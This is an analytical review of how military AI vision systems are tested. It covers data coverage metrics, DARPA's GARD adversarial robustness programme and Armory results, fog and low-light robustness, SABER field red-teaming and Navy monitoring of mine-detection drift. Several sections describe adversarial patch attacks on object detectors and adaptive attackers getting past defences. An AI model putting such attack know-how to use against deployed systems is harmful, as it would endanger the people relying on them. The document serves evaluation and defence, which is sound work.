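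The table suggests that a detector would lose more by moving north than by moving south, and this is what happened. The southern detector's performance dropped in the north, where its accuracy was 93 percent, but a detector trained in the north had no such drop in the south (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*).

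This evidence is encouraging but rather weak. The researchers compared one pair of regions, and a random guess would have had a 50 percent chance of picking the right direction. The measure also did not predict the size of the drop, so a commander could not tell from a set difference of 12 percent whether to expect 93 percent accuracy or 60 percent.

The group also used the missing combinations to choose new training images. It looked for combinations of five values that were missing from the southern images and added the northern images that contained them. This yielded 146 images when the combination had to include the label and 157 when it did not have to.

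| Training | Accuracy on northern images |
|---|---|
| Southern images only | 93% |
| Plus 146 or 157 random northern images | 95% |
| Plus 146 images with missing combinations that include the label | 96% |
| Plus 157 images with any missing combination | 97% |
| Last convolutional layer retrained on 80% of the northern images | 98% |

The comparison with random images is flawed because the researchers removed the added images from the northern test set. The detector given the targeted images was therefore not tested on the unfamiliar ones, while the detector given random images was still tested on most of them. At 95 percent accuracy on 10,000 images, a detector makes about 500 errors. If all 146 unfamiliar images were among those errors, removing them alone would raise the score to 96.4 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, but it could account for the whole one-point advantage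 of the 146 images and much of the two-point advantage of the 157. Scoring both detectors on the same northern images would have shown how much of the advantage was real.

In the group's proposed certification process, the operator sets the required accuracy for the new place. A small change in this mission-specific threshold greatly changed the amount of training data needed. The requirement is 98 percent on one of the 2020 slides and 97 percent in the summary. For 97 percent, 157 extra images were enough. The only training that reached 98 percent used about 8,000 labelled images from the north, which a force may not have at the start of a campaign.

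### Choosing the factors

A coverage percentage depends on the list of factors, so whoever writes the list can change the score without changing the data. For example, if the owner of the test set that scored 29 out of 30 drops season from the list, the set covers all 16 remaining pairs. If a tester instead adds day and night to the original list, and every image was taken in daytime, the score falls to 38 out of 48, or 79 percent.

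An experiment with handwritten digits shows what happens when a relevant factor is missing. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same title as the 2024 slides, trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They used four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map where a second network had placed similar images close together.

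| Rotation | Accuracy | Combinations in the upright images but not the rotated ones | Combinations in the rotated images but not the upright ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

When the researchers left out the map region, the correlation between coverage and errors disappeared. Turning a digit on its side hardly changes its loop or its ink, so a tester who measured only the other three factors would have had no warning that the model was wrong five times in six.

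A tester preparing for rotated digits would naturally look at the table's last column, which shows what is new in the target. That figure stayed between 5 and 10 percent at every rotation while accuracy collapsed. The column that tracked accuracy shows the reverse, the training combinations missing from the rotated images. In California, however, the usual measure of what is new in the target gave the right warning. Because the two experiments support different versions of the measure, it is hard to say which version should have a limit.

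Coverage was more useful for sorting individual images. At 30 degrees, the network was correct on 76 percent of images whose pairs all appeared in training and 51 percent of the others. But at 90 degrees it was correct on only 21 percent of the images whose pairs all appeared in training, so coverage did not guarantee good performance.

Testers can check by experiment which factors matter. Lanus and colleagues at Virginia Tech did so with RarePlanes, a public collection of satellite images of aircraft, by training models with and without images that had particular values of a factor and comparing the results. They found clear effects for the type of natural environment, the hour of day and the image resolution, but not for the viewing angle. Season had a detectable effect on recall but not on precision, although in 15 such comparisons one result that strong could easily occur by chance.

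A force should be careful about dropping viewing angle from its list because of this result. Viewing angle was one of the three things that changed when the Air Force recogniser failed. A factor that has little effect on performance within the range covered by one collection can have a large effect outside that range.

Measuring coverage requires the developer's knowledge of the training data and the military unit's knowledge of where it will operate. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that the Pentagon may have no right to see a company's data, while secrecy may prevent it from sharing its own. Set-difference coverage is practical here because it needs only the list of combinations in each dataset. A contract could require the supplier to hand over that list without the images.

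### How often each condition occurs

A combination counts as present whether it appears once or 10,000 times. This is reasonable for conventional software, where a fault that depends on a particular input usually shows up the first time a tester tries that input. But a learned model needs repeated examples and may learn nothing from one picture of a tank in snow.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, therefore measured how often each combination appears in the training data. In a pilot study with several older machine-learning methods, they found that uneven frequencies could lower or raise performance, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect. These results do not support a rule that every condition must appear equally often.

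Measured accuracy also depends on how often each attribute appears in the test set. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) tested a model that recognises attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer had reported about 95.5 percent accuracy. A test set that gave all combinations of attributes equal weight produced a significantly different figure. The result came much closer to the developer's when the test set matched how common each attribute was, and closer still when it also included the links between attributes, such as age and height.

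They conclude that testing combinations alone is insufficient. For a military tester, agreement with the developer's figure matters less than agreement with the mission, but the same weighting works for both:

expected recall = sum over conditions of (share of targets met in that condition × recall in that condition)

Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of vehicles in all conditions except desert winters, where it finds 40 percent. A test with equal numbers of vehicles in each of the six combinations of terrain and season gives a recall of about 82 percent. A force that meets 1 percent of its targets in desert winters should expect 89.5 percent, and one that fights only in desert winters should expect 40 percent. If the test reported recall separately for each condition, both forces could calculate their own figure from it.

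Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest dividing the conditions until the chance of failure is the same throughout each group. They calculate that testers need at least 9,326 cases to confirm a failure rate of 5 percent to within half a percentage point in one group, at fairly lenient error levels. Doing this for all 24 complete combinations in the earlier example would take about 224,000 cases. They would reduce the number by concentrating tests on conditions that are common or where the result is most uncertain.

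### Distance between images

Distance-based coverage does not need a list of factors. A pre-trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images lie close together. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) give the basic definition in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*. A point is covered if the dataset has at least k examples within a distance ρ of it. They leave the choice of k and ρ to people who know the application.

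Testers can calculate this with DataEval (2026), an open-source tool for checking computer vision data and models that works with JATIC, the Pentagon's suite of AI testing software. It offers two methods, both of which by default look for 20 neighbours:

- The fixed method chooses a radius within which an image would have about 40 neighbours if the images were spread evenly. It flags an image with fewer than 20. In practice, embeddings are almost never spread evenly.
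- The adaptive method, which is the default, measures how far each image is from its 20th nearest neighbour and flags the most isolated 1 percent.

The adaptive method cannot provide a pass mark, because DataEval flags 1 percent of the images in any dataset, good or bad. It is useful for showing an analyst which images to look at first.

Using distances can reveal conditions that nobody thought to list. An earlier guide, DataEval's *Coverage*, gives the example of a dataset with many images of cows but only one or two of cows on beaches. The tool would flag those images without identifying what makes them unusual, so a person would still have to recognize that it was the beach.

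Conditions that are missing from the dataset altogether are harder to detect. If every image shows a desert in summer, each may have many close neighbours even though the dataset has no winter images. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* describes vehicle images from city, suburb and countryside, all taken in daylight with the same sensor and in similar weather. Each group looks well covered. A separate completeness score, which measures how many of the embedding's dimensions the data actually use, would be low, indicating a problem but not that night images were missing. The results also depend on the network that produces the embeddings. A network that is poor at distinguishing military vehicles would place different vehicles close together and make the data look better covered than they are.

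A more direct check is to compare the dataset with images from the mission. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) did this for the California aircraft using KL divergence, a measure that grows as two sets of data differ more. The distance from the southern aircraft was 0.94 for northern aircraft that the detector recognised and 1.99 for those it missed. For images without aircraft, the distance was 2.34 for correct answers and 3.11 for wrong ones.

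Errors were more common at greater distances in both cases, but no single cut-off would work for both. A limit of 2 would accept the aircraft the detector missed and reject the empty scenes it classified correctly. Asudeh and colleagues likewise warn that poor coverage is a risk but does not always mean a poor model. A gap in coverage far from the boundary between two classes may do no harm.

### Activity inside the network

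Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's neurons that at least one test input activates. Neurons are the small units that make up the network, and each outputs a number. Testers count a neuron as active if its output exceeds a chosen level. If a test set activates 900 of 1,000 neurons, the coverage is 90 percent. The metric is modeled on a common check for conventional software, which measures the share of lines of code that the tests have run.

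Neuron coverage is only weakly analogous to code coverage. A fault in conventional code is in particular lines, and a test has to run those lines to expose it. A network's learned behavior is spread across many coefficients, so activating a neuron once reveals little about whether it contributes to right answers. In 2019 Li and colleagues reported early experiments that found no correlation between a test set's neuron-level coverage and the number of natural inputs that a network misclassified. They also argued that most untried combinations of neuron activity correspond to artificial, adversarial inputs. If so, testers who tried to raise coverage would mostly add inputs that a sensor would never record.

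Cody and colleagues say their digit experiment refutes the claim about correlation. But the experiment measured combinations in the data, not in the neurons, so it supports a different measure and does not answer the objection to neuron coverage. They also concede that the criticism about artificial inputs may hold for neuron-level methods.

Testers also need access to the model's internals, which governments often do not acquire when they buy a model. Counting combinations of neurons can take a lot of computation on large models, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). Some newer methods in that survey return to measuring coverage of the data. One, CIT4DNN, divides a learned map of the images into regions and generates tests for combinations of those regions.

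### A pass mark for coverage

A rule such as "at least 95 percent pairwise coverage" would be easy to write into every contract, but the desert winter example would pass it, and a supplier could pass more easily by listing a few factors than by honestly listing many. Fixing the factors, bins and value of t for all overhead vehicle detectors would make their scores comparable, but a detector could still fail in the missing 5 percent of combinations.

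Researchers in other fields have set fixed thresholds for coverage. *Identifying low-quality features and suboptimal models to enhance phenotype prediction*, a study of predicting biological traits, treats a model as suitable for new data if more than half of the new data points have training examples nearby. By the same threshold, a targeting detector would be suitable for a mission in which almost half of the images were unlike anything in its training data.

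A more defensible common rule would require test data for every combination expected under the mission plan, with a minimum number of images and a separate recall figure for each. All programmes could follow that rule and publish their gaps in the same format, but the list of combinations would differ between missions and would need revising whenever conditions changed after fielding.

The Virginia Tech group has built its measures into a tool called CODEX, the subject of a 2025 conference paper listed in *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation*. The group's 2024 slides describe a sponsor with a model trained in the desert and a mission coming up in the Arctic. If the training data cover Arctic conditions well enough (the slides give no percentage), the sponsor uses the model, and if another model has better coverage, the sponsor uses that one. Otherwise the sponsor collects or generates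 images to fill the gaps and retrains the model, or has the system alert a human supervisor whenever it operates in conditions the data don't cover.

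## Measuring robustness in DARPA's GARD programme

Once testers know which conditions their data lack, they can create some of those conditions artificially in a robustness test. Natural robustness is how well a model performs in haze, blur or darkness, or with a different sensor. Adversarial robustness is how well it performs when somebody alters the input to cause an error. One example is a sticker, known as an adversarial patch, that makes software miss a tank or mistake it for a school bus, according to a DARPA official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

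The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, ran a programme on adversarial robustness called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). GARD's test software later became part of the Pentagon's test suite.

### Aims, dates and targets

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, outlined 48 months of work starting in December 2019. A 12-month first phase would cover single sensors. An 18-month second phase would add multiple sensors, and an 18-month third phase would add mixed sensor types and defences that adapt during use. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that hold against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for comparing those defences in realistic scenarios.

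The call excluded military systems and military datasets. It also excluded general robustness to noise, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs so unlikely that random-noise tests would never include them. A good GARD score was therefore never meant as evidence that a particular weapon would work in fog or under attack.

DARPA scored a defence from four measurements of accuracy:

- N: no attack and no defence
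- P: under attack, with no defence
- B: under attack, with an existing defence
- M: under attack, with the new defence

From these it calculated two ratios:

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a detector's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.30 under attack. An existing defence raises it to 0.42 and a new one to 0.66. The new defence recovers 0.36 of the lost 0.60, or 60 percent, three times as much as the existing defence.

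For still images, the targets for the share recovered were 30 percent in the first phase, 70 percent in the second and 95 percent in the third. New defences also had to recover 1.3 times as much as the existing defence in the first phase, 2 times as much in the second and 3 times as much in the third. For sound and video, the third-phase target was 100 times as much.

Whether the second set of targets can be met depends heavily on how poor the existing defence is. If a defence can at best recover all of the loss caused by an attack, a threefold improvement is possible only where the existing defence recovers a third of that loss or less, and a hundredfold improvement only where it recovers 1 percent or less.

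Within each phase, these thresholds were common to every scenario. But DARPA wrote that "meaningful assessment of the security implications depends on the threat context". It planned to give each scenario its own priorities, for instance by penalising some errors more than others. It also planned to weigh a missed or exceeded target against the computing power the defence needed.

### What Armory measured

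Two Six Technologies developed GARD's testbed, Armory. A companion library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), contains attacks and defences, and IBM is one of its main developers. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6* that Armory was for people who test AI systems and ART for people who build them. According to the documentation copied in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a tester describes an evaluation in a configuration file and can swap one attack or defence for another. This makes it easy to run the same attack against several defences.

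Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for detectors in simulated street and overhead scenes. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises precision and recall across all decision thresholds. The table shows some of the results for two patch attacks, one much stronger than the other. The last column gives the values from DARPA's first formula.

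| View and sensors | Attack | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, baseline defence | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead, colour | Stronger | 0.65 | 0.05 | Not available | – |
| Overhead, colour | Weaker | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −14% |
| Overhead, colour and depth | Stronger | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 4% |
| Street, colour and depth | Stronger | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 18% |
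| Street, colour and depth | Weaker | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 89% |

In the first row, the share of objects found fell from 68 to 19 percent, while false detections rose from about 3 to 56 per image. An analyst using this detector would miss most of the real targets and have 18 times as many false detections to check.

In the street rows, one defence on one detector recovered 89 percent of the loss from the weaker attack and 18 percent from the stronger one. It would have met DARPA's second-phase target against the weaker attack but missed the first-phase target against the stronger one.

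In the second row, the defence made the detector worse under attack. It also lowered the score without an attack from 0.65 to 0.59. DARPA's formula leaves out this drop because N is measured without the defence. If a force expects few attacks, its detector would perform at this lower level nearly all the time.

Each row comes from only 20 test items, so small differences mean little. The defences are baselines for comparison, so the table shows how vulnerable ordinary detectors were in simulation, but not whether GARD's own defences reached 95 percent.

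### Attacks tried and guarantees proved

A tester who wants a single figure for adversarial robustness can report the worst case within a stated limit, such as a maximum patch size or a maximum change to each pixel. The worst case is the lowest score that any permitted change could cause. Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers use attack programs to search for damaging ones. The lowest score they find is an upper bound on the true worst case, because a better search might find a lower one. A tester who ran only the weaker attack on Armory's overhead colour detector would have reported 0.43, when the true worst case was 0.05 or lower.

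Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, such as making a detector miss an object. It has the same weakness. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, one attack succeeded 99 percent of the time, with or without the baseline defence. Another succeeded 56 percent of the time without the defence and 61 percent with it.

*PAD* (2024) reports a far better result for a newer defence, which cut the attack success rate to 2.27 percent on APRICOT, a GARD collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. But those patches already existed, so their designers could not adapt them to the defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who do adapt can substantially bypass existing patch defences, although defences with complex or randomised models held up relatively well. A low attack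 success rate with old patches is therefore weak evidence of how a defence would perform against an enemy who has studied it. Draper did not expect any single defence to stay perfect.

A certified radius replaces trials with a mathematical proof. For a model f and an input x, it is the largest r for which someone can prove that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ of size r or less

Testers can then report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. This is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack of size up to r. If a model has 70 percent accuracy under the strongest known attack of size r and 40 percent certified accuracy at the same r, its worst-case accuracy is between 40 and 70 percent.

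The proof covers only changes that are small by the chosen measure of size. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, size is measured as straight-line distance, and an image has a certified radius of 2. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts each of the three colour values by 0.5 has a size of √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43. The patch is far outside the guarantee, even though it may cover a tiny part of the picture. DARPA raised this problem in its 2019 call, noting that training against small, bounded changes left models open to other kinds of attack.

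Researchers have also devised conditional guarantees against patches. The defence in *Segment and Complete* (2021) is certain to remove a whole patch if its first estimate of the patch's outline is close enough to the true one. Testers can check that condition on images where they placed the patch themselves, but a crew in combat can't check it because they don't know the true outline.

Digital tests can also exaggerate the danger. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested printed patches at a property in the California desert, where a drone filmed a Jeep driving around. The team collected 22 video sequences, mostly from about 400 feet, and ran four versions of a common detector on them. The printed patches were "entirely ineffective". Glare, dust, distance and viewing angle all changed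 how a patch looked on camera.

The experiment is a useful but narrow correction to Armory's simulated results. It used a single site and patches from one attack method, and the researchers judged some of the results by eye. They limited their conclusion to the models and attacks of the time, and an enemy has had more than four years since to improve the attacks.

### Fog, smoke and darkness

To test robustness to natural conditions such as fog, testers usually make the condition more severe in steps and record the score at each step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied ten levels of artificial fog to video of drones filmed from the ground. The detector, an older model called YOLOv5m, lost 96 percent of its mAP between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the loss in the lighter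 half of the range. A test that compared only "clear" with "foggy" would have missed the point at which the detector stopped being reliable.

The fog in this experiment was thickest at the centre of the frame, where the camera operators had kept the drones. The results may therefore overstate the effect of evenly spread fog.

Newer detectors have similar trouble. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on ordinary photographs with added corruption, and all four lost accuracy steadily as the corruption grew.

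*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) compared YOLOv11, RT-DETR and the older Faster R-CNN on a task closer to military reconnaissance, finding people in drone images during search and rescue. It tested each detector on two datasets, using clean images and nine simulated effects at three strengths each. That made 28 conditions per detector on each dataset, or 168 in all. It set each detector's decision threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, because a crew cannot know the best setting for each kind of weather in advance.

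On one of the datasets, rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11 percent. The strongest low-light setting, a dim dusk with about 4.5 percent of the original light, reduced recall to zero for every detector on both datasets. mAP also collapsed, so the decision threshold was not the cause. Results on 300 real night images were close to the simulated ones, with 2 of 759 people detected.

Training on milder darkness raised recall by 0.06 to 0.19 at the strongest simulated setting, but the improvement did not carry over to the real night images. A supplier could improve its score on a simulated robustness test without making the system better at night.

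A requirement for robustness "in haze" would also be too vague. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, yet YOLOv11's recall was 0.39 in smoke and 0.06 in dust. The output gave no warning of these failures, because a detector that misses everyone in view returns the same empty frame as one pointed at an empty field. An alarm for light levels below the tested range would at least tell the operator that an empty frame is weak evidence that nobody is there.

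Evidence on vision-language models, which handle both images and text, is thinner. *REOBench* (2025) tests the robustness of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) for satellite and aerial imagery. When a model takes text prompts, the wording of the prompt is another test condition. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), on models that mark the parts of a satellite image named in a prompt, argues for using the same class names and reference labels on clean and corrupted images so that the scores are comparable. A prompt chosen on clean images may still work in fog, but fog can also hide the fine detail that separates neighbouring regions. Evaluators should therefore report both the prompt and the weather with any robustness score for such a model.

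### Choosing between two detectors

Every robustness figure assumes a set of conditions or an adversary of stated strength, and somebody has to choose them. Suppose a force is comparing two detectors. Model A scores 0.90 in clear air and 0.60 in haze, and model B scores 0.84 and 0.78. Weighting each score by how often its condition occurs, as with recall in desert winters, gives the averages in the last two columns:

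| | Clear air | Haze | Haze 10% of the time | Haze 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Model B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

If h is the share of the time with haze, model A's average is 0.90 − 0.30h and model B's is 0.84 − 0.06h, so A is better only when haze is present less than 25 percent of the time. If both models were tested with haze 10 percent of the time, a common acceptance threshold of 0.85 would admit A and reject B. A unit in a region with haze 60 percent of the time would then receive the worse detector for its conditions.

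The fog experiment is a real example of this choice. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second model on both clear and foggy images. It gained up to 0.320 mAP in fog and lost 9.1 percent in clear air. Since mAP cannot exceed 1, the loss was at most 0.091. At the fog level with the largest gain, the second model therefore has the better average if fog is present more than 0.091 / (0.091 + 0.320), or about 22 percent, of the time. At levels with a smaller gain, fog would need to be present more often.

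A serious objection to averages of this kind is that an enemy can exploit a detector's weakness by laying smoke or waiting for fog before moving. Past weather records would then be a poor guide to h. A commander facing such an enemy has good reason to compare the worst cases, 0.60 for A and 0.78 for B, and choose B even in a dry climate.

The objection is right about deliberate enemies, and it makes worst-case limits more suitable than averages for much of targeting. But the worst case also needs a limit, because an enemy free to do anything could hide every vehicle indoors, and every camera-based detector would score zero. Suppose intelligence officers believe that the enemy can put smoke over at most 20 percent of the vehicles a drone passes, and that the air is otherwise clear. Both detectors do worst when the enemy uses all of its smoke, and A still leads, 0.84 to 0.83. If the enemy can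 cover 40 percent, B leads, 0.82 to 0.78. The force now has to estimate what the enemy can do instead of what the weather will be, and both vary from one mission to another.

### The Pentagon's tools and the SABER programme

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said that DARPA had given some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending.

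CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide deck from the month before, lists Armory and ART among the tools in JATIC. It also lists the Natural Robustness Toolkit from the software company Kitware, which alters images using models of how real sensors behave. Military testers can therefore use JATIC to examine both natural and adversarial robustness. HEART, added later, packages some of ART's methods for these testers, with guides and an interface that needs little programming.

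CDAO limited JATIC to testing models, partly because such tools are useful across many missions and systems. It expected the choice of measures to vary more. In its slides, it warns programmes that "your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system" and advises them to keep revising algorithmic and operational measures.

A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests these attacks in the field. DARPA's *SABER* says that most earlier tests were tightly controlled, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". SABER is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, to test ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, did not mention GARD in his introductory slides, so it is unclear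 how much of GARD's software SABER reuses.

SABER measures robustness by how much attacks affect a mission. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the first exercise tests how far the red team can reduce a driverless vehicle's average speed, and the second tests how often it can make a drone's mission fail. This avoids a weakness of GARD's scores, which may not reflect an attack's effect on the mission. For example, an attack that halves a detector's mAP might hardly slow a vehicle that also has radar.

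The programme combines three quantities into a score for the red team:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled for comparison, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose a slow, expensive attack has P = 0.2 and T = C = 0.8, while a quick, cheap one has P = 0.6 and T = C = 0.2. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the expensive attack scores 3.1 and the cheap one 1.9. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the expensive attack scores 1.5 and the cheap one 3.6. Whoever sets the weights is therefore judging how much time and money the enemy has, for example whether it is a rich state with months to prepare or a militia with a few days.

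Bastian calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, but a low value seems to indicate a high risk, because 1/R falls when an attack does more damage, works faster or uses fewer resources.

SABER sets the red team targets of raising R 20 percent above its starting level by the third experiment of each exercise and 40 percent by the fourth. It sets no performance threshold for the vehicle or the drone.

Field results may take some time. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. SABER excludes language models and other foundation models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)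 Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), so a force that wants to field a vision-language model will need evidence from another source.

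## Detecting drift in US Navy mine hunting

Testers change a model's inputs on purpose in a robustness test, but the inputs also drift on their own once the model is in service. The US Navy had this problem with the models its underwater drones use to find mines. It responded with Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), a set of tools for monitoring these models in the field and retraining them quickly.

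### Monitoring and retraining in Project AMMO

The Navy's drones search the seabed with cameras and side-scan sonar, which builds an image from the echoes of sound pulses. Sailors used to go through the footage themselves to tell explosives from objects such as fish traps. Recognition models now do most of this sorting, and sailors review the images the models pick out.

Before AMMO, the Navy had no way to monitor these models at scale after deployment, according to Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, looked for companies that could help. It chose Domino, Arize AI, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases, which supplied tools for tracking, changing and redeploying models. Other developers, including Northrop Grumman, SeeByte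 and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, provided the recognition models, ExecutiveBiz reported.

In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. According to Fiddler AI, the tools cut update time by 97 percent, from six months to a few days. Domino says deployment time fell from six months to six days, and retraining time from twelve months to six days. Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that part of the gain came from sending new models to the drones remotely when they surface. Previously, crews had to take the drones out of the water.

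The programme has since grown. The five companies' first contracts had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. Domino won a further $16.5 million in 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In April 2026 the Department of War announced a one-year contract for $16.6 million, which would rise to about $99.7 million if the Navy takes up all four option years. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, connected the contract with clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer told him that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". Retraining them that quickly would require correctly labelled sonar images of Iranian mines.

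These results are about speed. Defense Innovation Unit officials also told Bloomberg that the AI had halved the time needed to search the seabed and that missions took two fewer days and 10 fewer sailors. But according to the trade outlet Verdict, the Navy started the project partly because its models were inaccurate. Domino says the intelligence is now more accurate, without giving recall or false-alarm rates.

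The Navy's AI strategy of July 2026 also emphasises speed. Its key metric is the time from raw data to an operational effect, as Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains. A force could shorten that time by testing less. A team that repeated the six-day cycle all year would produce about 60 models, and each would need its own acceptance test.

### What changes under water

On flat sand, a mine tends to stand out in a sonar image as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it. Boulders on a rocky seabed produce similar echoes and shadows. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, describes existing recognition algorithms as designed for uniform seabeds with little marine life. They perform worse in coastal waters, where they have trouble telling targets from clutter caused by marine life.

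Water conditions and mines also vary. Differences in temperature and salinity bend the path of sound, so the same object can look different on another day. The U.S. Navy and Marine Corps doctrine manual *Mine Warfare* (1996) warns that strong currents drag moored mines deeper and that mines on a slope may collect at its lowest point. It also lists camouflage, sound-absorbing coatings and dummy mines among the ways to defeat mine hunters.

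Engineers distinguish three kinds of drift, though they do not all use the terms in the same way:

- Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as more images of rock.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and its correct answer. If an enemy starts hiding explosives in fish traps, an image that used to show a harmless object now shows a mine.
- Model drift is a decline in the model's performance over time, which either of the others can cause. A mine detector itself stays the same between updates, unlike an AI agent that accumulates memory.

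Data drift is a change in P(x), the frequency of each input x. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability that y is the correct answer given input x. A monitor that checks only inputs can detect data drift but not concept drift, because the fish traps would look exactly as they did before.

### The clearance that a mission needs

How much model drift the Navy can tolerate depends on the operation. According to the 1996 manual, the mine countermeasures commander recommends an objective, a measure of effectiveness and a risk directive for each operation, and the battle force commander then chooses them.

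One common measure is the clearance level, the share of mines removed. Another is the remaining risk to ships, which Rosenthal, a statistician at a Navy research centre, defines in *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity* as the probability that a ship on a set route suffers mine damage bad enough to make it abort its mission. Rosenthal explains that if one pass does not bring the risk down to the threshold, the staff plan another over the same area.

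The 1991 Gulf War showed why commanders need the second measure. Minesweepers off Kuwait planned to reach 80 percent clearance in 18 days, but the officers planning a landing could not tell from that figure how likely their ships were to hit a mine. According to CNA's *Analysis in Combat*, the analyst Marvin Pokrant estimated that at 80 percent clearance there was a 40 percent chance that one of seven warships would hit a mine in a week. Stopping at 60 percent would save five days, but one of the ships would probably hit a mine.

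A short calculation gives a similar answer. Reducing clearance from 80 to 60 percent doubles the number of mines left. If each mine poses an independent risk, the chance of no strike falls from 60 to 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), so the chance of at least one strike rises from 40 to 64 percent.

The same clearance level is much safer where there are fewer mines, so judging the risk requires an estimate of how many there are. Rosenthal criticises traditional methods that treat every number of mines as equally likely. He calculates that in practice this gives about the same results as expecting a quadrillion mines, enough to cover the world's oceans at intervals of 0.6 metres.

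A threshold set for each mission can also be loosened to meet the schedule. *A new risk model for mine counter operations* (Craig, 2020) describes the clearance of a waterway into Iraq in 2003. Clearance was expected to take about four weeks, but a British ship carrying humanitarian supplies was due in 24 hours. Whatever risk remained after 24 hours of clearance became the acceptable level. The decision may well have been right, since people needed the supplies, but a threshold defined this way cannot give anyone a reason to stop an operation.

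### Comparing recent images with a reference

To look for data drift, a team compares a window of recent images, such as the last 1,000, with a reference set, ideally the images on which testers measured the model's performance. The team describes both sets in the same terms, which could be categories such as seabed type, a number such as average brightness, or the embeddings that researchers also use to measure test-data coverage. It then calculates how much the two sets differ and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a chosen value.

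For categories, a common choice is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum over categories of (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share / reference share)

The index is zero when the shares are identical and increases as they differ more. It cannot be calculated if a category is empty in one of the sets, so analysts merge categories or add a small number to each count.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is for a single number, such as brightness. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, meaning the shares of images that fall below each possible value. If 40 percent of reference images are darker than some level but only 25 percent of recent ones are, the gap at that level is 0.15. With n reference images and m recent ones, a gap arises by chance in about 5 percent of cases when it exceeds

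1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

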